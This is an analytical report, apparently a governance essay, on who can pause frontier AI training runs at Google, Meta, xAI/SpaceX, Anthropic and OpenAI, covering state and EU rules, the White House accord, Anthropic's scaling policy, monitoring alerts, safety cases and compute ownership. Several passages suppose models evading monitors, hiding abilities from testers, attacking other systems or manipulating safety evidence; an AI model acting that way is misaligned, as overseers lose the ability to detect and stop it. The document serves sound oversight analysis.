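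Musk told Tesla's investors in 2025 that he wanted enough power to steer the company well, but that it should still be possible to remove him "if I go crazy", according to Mint. Wang and Binnie describe an arrangement at SpaceX that gives him the kind of control he said he should not have at Tesla.

A pause that depends on one person's authority is also easy to end. Musk could stop a Grok run one evening and restart it the next morning because his engineers told him they had fixed the fault. He might be right to restart it, but xAI's framework would not require him to show the evidence to anyone independent of him first.

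### What outside rules require

The main rules that apply to these companies do not require them to give someone else the power to stop a training run, although legislators could require this. Some of the rules attach conditions to development or call for independent oversight.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of oversight | Must anyone be able to stop training? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
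| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A published framework that covers internal governance | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; the European Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body | No, but companies that sign agree not to continue development if the risks are unacceptable | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying law |
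| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | An outside auditor and an independent board committee | No | None |

### California and New York

California's law mainly makes developers disclose what they do. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), they must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must cover the company's internal governance controls, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and the largest developers must also report on risks from using models internally. Because the company designs these controls, it could comply by publishing a framework in which the chief executive makes every decision.

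The law gives directors a small role. Large developers must set up an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These updates keep a board informed about persistent problems, but a training run that became dangerous soon after one update could end before the next.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. But the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own published framework, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. If Meta continued to develop a Critical model without the safeguards it has promised, California might have a case. Google would be harder to pursue for the same conduct, because its framework does not make further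 development depend on those safeguards.

A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to promise less. The penalty is also small. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a $1 million fine would add less than 1% to the cost of finishing a run.

Earlier Californian proposals were more demanding. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, they would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain models (a technical shutdown, unrelated to the Anthropic shareholder provision with the same nickname). SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers, before training a model, to build the ability to shut it down completely, including stopping the training itself. The bill would have left that ability with the developer and given no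 independent body the right to stop a run.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text close to California's and removed the prohibition. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The prohibition would have applied to release, so even if it had stayed in the law, developers would still have made their own decisions about training.

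### The EU's code of practice

Europe comes closest to setting a legal condition on training. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. xAI's promise about development repeats this commitment almost word for word.

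The code also asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, and it treats a board committee or a separate independent council as a suitable choice. It does not require that body to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so a company can let its managers decide to continue a run and have a board committee check that they followed the process.

Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show the European Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The possible fines are large enough to influence all three. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was over $400 billion, so a fine of 3% would be about $12 billion.

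The Commission's authority to use these powers against a run in progress is less certain. The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, although signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life. The Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those powers apply to products that customers already have. An official who learned of a dangerous run could ask questions and warn of a later fine, but would probably struggle to compel an immediate halt.

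### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

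The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
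3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company resolves the problems they find.

The accord is weaker than the state laws because no one can enforce it, but its terms are broader. They explicitly cover training and give outside directors a role in the process at companies whose own frameworks barely mention the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on what the auditor will examine.

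A company could use the fourth layer to support a pause right. A committee that must ensure a problem is resolved could argue that the run has to stop until engineers fix it. Managers could reply that the committee's job is to receive reports and follow up on them. The board would settle the disagreement in the resolution that creates the committee, where one sentence authorising its members to halt a run would be enough.

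The timetable that the companies agreed with the White House on 3 December does not call for giving a board committee the authority to pause a training run. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord. A committee could find every control in place and still have no authority over a run that the controls had shown to be dangerous.

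Founder control would limit such a committee even if it had full authority. Independent directors at SpaceX might have no job at the company and no business with it. They could stop a training run, but if Musk disagreed, he could then have them replaced, as Zuckerberg could at Meta. A committee would be more secure if the company's charter protected its members from removal during a pause, but the founders would have to vote for that protection.

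The industry may set more detailed standards of its own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could require each member's board committee to have authority to halt training, and could ask auditors to test that authority with a drill on a live run. The article does not name Meta or SpaceX as backers of the plan.

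## How a board learns that a run is dangerous, and what obliges it to act

An independent body is usually the last to hear that a training run has become dangerous. Monitoring software detects the dangerous behaviour first, and the warning then has to pass through safety staff, an internal advisory group and the chief executive. OpenAI allows an hour in total for the first stages, but no published deadline covers the rest. Few written rules oblige directors or trustees to stop the run even after they receive the warning.

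### From the monitor to the boardroom

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Programs called activation classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. Suspicious cases go to an automated investigator. It reviews the whole sequence of events, including the model's tool use and any visible reasoning, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards.

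OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Suppose a model starts to evade its monitoring software at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and a classifier detects it immediately. The alert should arrive by 2:30, and staff should have paused the run by 3:00, probably before the directors have heard about it.

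The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. During reinforcement learning, the rollout workers do the inference, which means running the model. If those workers cost $10 million to run, monitoring them would cost roughly another $2 million. The 20% doesn't apply to the learners, so the cost of the whole run rises by less than that.

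An hour is fast, but it is counted only from when the software detects something. Anthropic discarded three days of the Mythos run in February, which suggests that some problems last for days before anyone acts. The duty to pause also applies only to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. A model that was learning to hide its abilities from testers might never breach one, although a board might find this concealment more worrying than a clumsy attempt to reach the internet.

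After the pause, the decision passes to more senior people in the company. Help Net Security lists the recipients of an urgent alert, and OpenAI's safety committee is not among them. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, internal councils at Google DeepMind would conduct a review if a model reached an alert threshold, so the warning might reach only employees.

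Managers have to filter the alerts. A monitor that checked a million tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms a day, more than part-time directors could investigate. A company could still require staff to tell the independent board about every pause that lasts longer than a day, and about any plan to restart a run after an unresolved alert. The board would then hear about a few serious cases while it could still influence the restart.

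### Hours for staff, months for trustees

No public calendar shows how often Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee meet, but the companies' reporting rules give some idea of how quickly information reaches the two bodies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company describes what its models can do and how it protects against misuse and accidents, and says whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

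| Who receives it | What they receive | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary | Target of 30 minutes, then 30 more to clear it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Management's decisions, for review | No published deadline |
| Anthropic's board | A confirmed breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk | "Promptly" |
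| Anthropic's board | An update on all reports of possible breaches | Every quarter |
| Anthropic's board and trustees | A Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic's trustees | Briefings on training, test results and safeguards | "Regularly" |

A Risk Report can also be out of date when it arrives, because it covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a danger emerged the day after that date, and the next report came out six months after the first, the trustees could wait about seven months to read about it in a scheduled report.

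Anthropic promises to publish an analysis sooner in the most worrying cases, within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than its earlier models. Some training runs take less than 30 days, and a model that is still in training may not yet be in internal use. The trustees' best chance of hearing about a run in progress is therefore a briefing, if one happens at the right time.

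### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Under Delaware's oversight duty, directors who know about a serious warning may not ignore it, but they may discuss it and let the run continue. A duty to stop has to come from somewhere else, usually the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt when a model reaches Critical capability without adequate safeguards, while Anthropic has dropped a broader rule it once had.

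The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. The system was loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the danger from its models grew faster than it could build the safeguards. But according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on Anthropic's governance, the first version also let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

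Version 2.0, in October 2024, retained the promise but gave staff more discretion over how to measure danger. It also allowed six months of improvements after pretraining, rather than three, to accumulate before a full assessment. Anthropic said the three-month interval had forced its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week and to 1.7 a year later, according to the essay. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

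Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment on 24 February. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic might consider a pause even when no rule required one. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trustees regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and a veto over who carries it out.

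### When Anthropic would delay now

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, describes three situations in which competitors' progress or safeguards affect what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
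| There is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Protection at least as good as theirs, as far as Anthropic can tell | Yes, until it catches up |
| There is "strong evidence" that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | "A significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |

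The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A model that evaded its monitors but met neither criterion would not trigger either promise.

The policy also leaves a gap between the two situations. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors are a few months behind, one careful and one careless. Anthropic cannot expect to keep its lead, so the first promise does not apply. The careless competitor has no strong safety argument, so the second does not apply either. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race with at least one careless company, which is when a dangerous run might be hardest to stop.

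Anthropic can still delay voluntarily. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company was holding back its next model by at least six weeks. He called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Managers can choose to slow down without a written trigger, but an independent body needs one when they don't want to.

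### Is a promise to stop alone worth keeping?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. It argues in its policy that if careful developers pause, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the careful developers would lose their chance to do research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

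GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, supports this argument with reservations. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it would not keep. GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still depend largely on the company's own account. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

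Critics object that people had already relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting the change in advance, but argues that it broke its word and made future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments. In a second article, Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

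*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* links each weakening of the policy to Anthropic's rising value, from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. The timing is consistent with investor influence but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic's models also became more capable and its competitors stronger over the same period. The essay also cites a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause under its policy, where the estimated chance fell from roughly a third to about 2% by June 2026. That estimate measures how little traders trusted the policy, and it doesn't rule out a voluntary delay like the one in November.

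Anthropic is probably right that it would not have kept an absolute promise to stop while its competitors continued. But instead of leaving the decision with managers, it could have promised that certain test results would halt a run for a week while the board and trustees met. A week's delay would set the company back much less than an indefinite pause, so it could keep such a promise even if its competitors made none.

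### One decision that needs the trustees

The policy gives Anthropic's trustees a direct vote in one situation. A developer can argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models pose much the same danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide and tell the board and trustees afterwards.

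This approval is the closest the trustees come to a pause right, and unlike their power over directors, it does not depend on winning a fourth board seat. Its weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. If the officer concludes that a model is safe enough in absolute terms, the company needs neither the marginal argument nor the trustees' approval. Managers who expected the trustees to object would have a reason to describe the risk as low.

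The policy also does not specify what happens to a training run if the trustees reject a report, which would cover models the company had already deployed, publicly or internally. Amodei might reasonably treat the rejection as a reason to stop developing the next model, but he could also revise the report and resubmit it. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, even if the trust does not consent.

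### Making the team prove that a run is safe

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems, and counts training as development. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training.

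Suppose a team wants to continue a reinforcement learning run for another two weeks. Its main claim might be that the model cannot cause serious harm before the next review. The team could support this with four narrower claims:

1. The model cannot reach systems outside the cluster. The evidence is a recent attempt by security staff to break out.
2. The monitor would catch an attempt to escape. The evidence is a test in which staff planted bad behaviour and counted how much of it the monitor found.
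3. The latest checkpoint lacks the skill to defeat both protections. The evidence is a set of capability tests.
4. Outsiders cannot steal the checkpoints. The evidence is an independent security review.

If new logs undermine a claim in the team's safety argument, the team has to repair the argument before it can continue the run. Usually, the body that wants a pause has to show that the run is dangerous, mostly with evidence that managers hold. If the monitor fails for six hours and nobody knows what the model did during that time, a director who has to prove danger has no evidence to present, but the gap counts against continuing if the team has to prove safety.

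If the board required an approved safety case before a run could continue, a tied vote would stop the run. Without that rule, a safety case is only a well-organised report that managers can approve themselves.

Safety cases could also stop harmless runs, since it is difficult to prove that a new kind of system will not do something. The people who write the case want the run to continue and may choose favourable evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic acknowledges that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence, so developers should consider that much of it may be suspect. Anthropic also concedes that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and says outside bodies should ideally judge its strength.

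Amodei has moved towards that position. Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he favours laws that would block the training and deployment of new models until developers have suitable safeguards. He suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Nolan reports that he also proposes mandatory risk assessments for internal training runs.

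Another of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Two weeks would be long enough for trustees to read a safety case, question its authors and meet. But the wait would come before a model helped develop its successor, so it would do little about a danger that emerged midway through the model's own training.

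### Evaluators inside the company

An independent body needs someone other than the team behind a run to check the team's evidence. An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company is willing to host evaluators whatever competitors do, but to slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

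Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would expand evaluators' access. Nearly four weeks later, the company was still finalising the contracts, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records about the attack on Hugging Face, but only after the damage was done. An evaluator who could read the logs during a run might warn the safety committee in time, if the contract allowed direct contact with its members. The committee would gain much less if every finding had to go through management first.

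Anthropic's trustees have a clearer connection to the reviewers of its Risk Reports, because they approve who is chosen. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to people there. The company shares each report with the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. This is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning over several months, but too slow for a run that might end next week. An outside review is required only if the trustees ask for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information.

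Anthropic also commissions a procedural review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its process, without judging whether the results were good. If Amodei properly considered a report and then let a dangerous run continue, the company could still pass the review. The outside auditor that the White House accord requires would examine controls, and might have the same limitation.

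### What staff can tell the board

Employees may notice a problem that the monitors miss. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must go to at least one board member.

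The anonymous channel suits a complaint that managers have broken a rule. It is less useful to an engineer who thinks a run is dangerous but can't point to a breach, and since February the policy has contained fewer rules about training to break. The board hears promptly only about reports that are substantiated and involve a material safety risk. It learns of the others in the quarterly update. An engineer with an urgent concern would probably do better to contact a director.

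Anthropic's policy helps by spreading information among people who might object. At least 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees receive the full Risk Report, and other staff with ordinary clearance receive a lightly redacted version. Until July 2026, all of them were entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The change may protect the company's secrets, but fewer people can now spot a mistake in the most sensitive passages.

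### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*) that the team still existed, and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

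In both accounts, different senior staff now handle different risks. In April 2025, a spokesperson had already told Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that preparedness work was spread across several teams and that the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. The team had also lost two heads in less than a year. The dispute may therefore be partly about whether several specialists reporting to one executive still count as a team.

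Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. This could make it harder for the safety committee to recognise a dangerous run. A cyber specialist might find that a model had become modestly better at hacking, and an expert on self-improvement might find that it had become slightly better at hiding its work. Together, the two findings could justify a pause. But specialists who work closely with the engineers may notice problems sooner than a separate team would, so the arrangement is not necessarily worse. The result depends on whether Jain or the advisory group combines the findings and passes them to the committee, which could check this by asking Jain for one assessment of each major run.

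### A letter to the safety committee

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

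They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. Monitoring is the first step in the warning system, and it relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If that reasoning becomes harder to read or stops reflecting what the model is doing, an automated investigator has less evidence to work with. Korbak had studied why this had happened in Astra-class models. The three urged developers not to adopt designs that would make the problem worse.

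OpenAI and the employees it dismissed disagree about the reasons. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation, and Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email through access the company had given her and reported it within minutes.

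OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond the events in the letter, but declined to give details. It repeated its commitment to outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to preserve the ability to monitor models.

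Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the investigation's findings. The safety committee has a better chance because it can demand information about safety practices. It has a reason to look into the case even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who worked with METR before October may now wonder whether the same conversations could cost them their jobs. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already did so productively, but it did not explain what the limits were.

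## How owning or renting the computers affects enforcement

An order to pause a training run has no effect until someone with access to the machines carries it out. At Google, that person is an employee of the company that owns the chips, the data centres and the cloud service. Anthropic's engineers can also end a run, but the machines belong to Amazon, Google, SpaceX or a financing company. Some of these suppliers own Anthropic shares and sell competing models. Who owns the computers affects how many people have to cooperate in a pause, who can check that it happened, and what it costs.

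### From the order to a stopped run

Suppose a board has ordered a pause because a model is evading its monitoring software during reinforcement learning. Staff then have four things to do:

1. End the run. Engineers stop the learners, the rollout workers and any programs the model has started. Because failures are routine, cluster software often restarts a failed job automatically, so engineers also have to switch that feature off.
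2. Save a checkpoint and the logs. If the model is attacking another system, staff should end the run at once and accept the loss of any work since the last save.
3. Restrict access. Security staff move the checkpoint to storage that only investigators can open. They also cancel the passwords and software keys that let other employees, or other programs, use the model.
4. Prevent a restart elsewhere. Someone lists every copy of the checkpoint, including copies in other data centres, and blocks any new job that tries to load one.

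Ending the run might take minutes. Preventing a restart is harder, because staff have to know about every saved copy of the model, and a director cannot easily tell whether a list of those copies is complete. Managers could obey an order to stop "the run in Texas" and continue training from a copy in Tennessee under another project name. The order should therefore name the model and all its checkpoints, rather than a job or a cluster.

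Some of the necessary controls already exist to prevent theft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to approve access to its model weights, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Both measures would also slow an employee who tried to move a checkpoint during a pause. But managers decide who can give the approvals, so the measures protect the company from a thief or a lone employee better than they protect a board from the company's managers.

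### Who controls the machines

The table shows the likely division of control under three arrangements. Many of the contracts are private, so details will vary.

| Control | Developer owns the site and chips | Developer leases chips in a dedicated site | Developer rents cloud capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the run | Developer | Developer | Developer, though the provider can shut down the machines |
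| Locking the checkpoint | Developer | Developer | Developer, using the provider's storage |
| Shutting people out of the cluster | Developer | Developer and the site's operator | Developer, though the provider can suspend the account |
| Cutting the power | Developer | The site's operator | The provider or its landlord |
| Blocking a restart on other clusters | Developer | Developer | Developer, since each provider controls only its own machines |

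A developer that rents its computers can pause a run without its suppliers' help. Suppliers matter mainly when managers refuse to carry out the board's order to pause, or when the board wants someone else to confirm that they complied.

Google is the clearest example of a full-stack owner, a developer that controls every layer from the chips to the finished model. It uses its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom helps to design, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could have a Gemini training run stopped without involving another company.

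SpaceX owns large training sites too. Its xAI unit built Colossus 1, in Memphis, to train Grok, but in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to Anthropic. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity to serve paying subscribers, so there may be no training run there for SpaceX to stop. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reports that SpaceX told its investors it still had enough computing power for its models and its customers. Musk's staff could stop a Grok run by themselves.

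Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet started came to about $321.4 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Several companies can be involved in supplying Anthropic with a single chip. At one planned site in Texas, Nvidia holds the lease, Hut 8 builds and operates the data centre, and the cloud provider Lambda buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to Anthropic (Financial Express, *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*). Hut 8 could presumably cut the power and Lambda could shut Anthropic out, but Anthropic's staff would choose which jobs to run.

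Under a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and hires contractors such as Fluidstack to operate the buildings. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. The new company will own the chips but has no evident role in deciding what runs on them.

Anthropic also has its own software for spreading work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. This makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, but it may also make a pause easier to evade, because managers who lost access to one supplier's machines could try to continue the run on another's. Moving a large run to a different kind of chip would still take engineering work, so a restart on similar chips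 is the more immediate risk.

OpenAI rents capacity from cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, and also helps pay for dedicated sites through Stargate, a $500 billion building programme. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX as partners expected to share the cost. OpenAI has more say over these sites than an ordinary tenant would, but it relies on partners for much of the construction, equipment and power. An order from its safety committee would go first to OpenAI's own engineers. Microsoft or Oracle would have to act only if the engineers refused, and the committee has no known contract with either company.

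### Could a supplier stop a customer's run?

If managers ignored an order to pause, an independent body might ask a supplier to cut off the run. The supplier could physically do so, but might lack the right, the evidence or the motive.

Standard cloud agreements commonly let a provider suspend a customer whose activity threatens the security of the service or of other people. These terms would probably cover a model that used rented machines to break into another company, but probably not one that was hiding its abilities from its testers. Large developers negotiate their own terms, and published accounts of Anthropic's contracts don't mention any right for the provider to suspend a run because the model is dangerous.

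The SpaceX deal may be an exception. *Anthropic's compute week*, a newsletter article by sensemaker, refers to a "reclaim clause", which suggests SpaceX can take capacity back in some circumstances. Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus mention only the right to end the contract with notice, so it would be unwise to rely on the clause to stop an unsafe training run.

Anthropic recognises that a supplier might cut it off. Its terms for business customers allow it to suspend service if a vendor "suspends or terminates" something the service needs, according to an excerpt published by ConductAtlas. The clause protects Anthropic from its customers' claims but does not specify what would entitle a vendor to cut it off.

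Even a supplier with a clear right to pause a training run would struggle to know when to use it. Amazon can measure how many chips Anthropic is using and how much power they draw, but it can't tell from this whether a model is evading monitoring. For that, it would need logs from Anthropic or a warning from someone who works there.

Wrongly stopping a run could also be expensive for the supplier. Anthropic can leave its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft if that supplier commits a serious breach and does not correct it. If Amazon cut off a run without good grounds and refused to restore service, Anthropic might use the dispute to escape a commitment of at least $110 billion. Amazon's lawyers would probably want a court order or an explicit contract term before they approved a shutdown requested by Anthropic's trustees.

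Suppliers also have conflicting motives. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia took part in the $26 billion private sale of shares that accompanied Anthropic's listing, with Nvidia set to buy $10 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Google could lose money on its investment if a long pause reduced Anthropic's value, but it could also gain customers for Gemini. If Google suspended a Claude run and cited safety, outsiders would struggle to tell which interest had prompted the decision. Anthropic warns in its filing that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

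Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic, has helped bring about the suspension of two Anthropic models without shutting off any computers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models worldwide. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the order was triggered by a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive had brought to the White House. At least six companies raised concerns with senior officials within a day. A supplier's warning can therefore influence the government, but this order covered the use of finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

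### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppliers want this guarantee before they spend billions on buildings and chips, and their lenders often want it too.

According to a Reuters report on Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus, carried by CNA in September 2026, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over ten years, and about 80% of this, or roughly $414 billion, was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. An amended filing on 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion through 2045, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The two totals cover different periods and kinds of agreement, so the 80% share cannot be applied to the larger one.

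Another amendment on 10 November raised the figures slightly, to $900.9 billion in total and $70.7 billion for the year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

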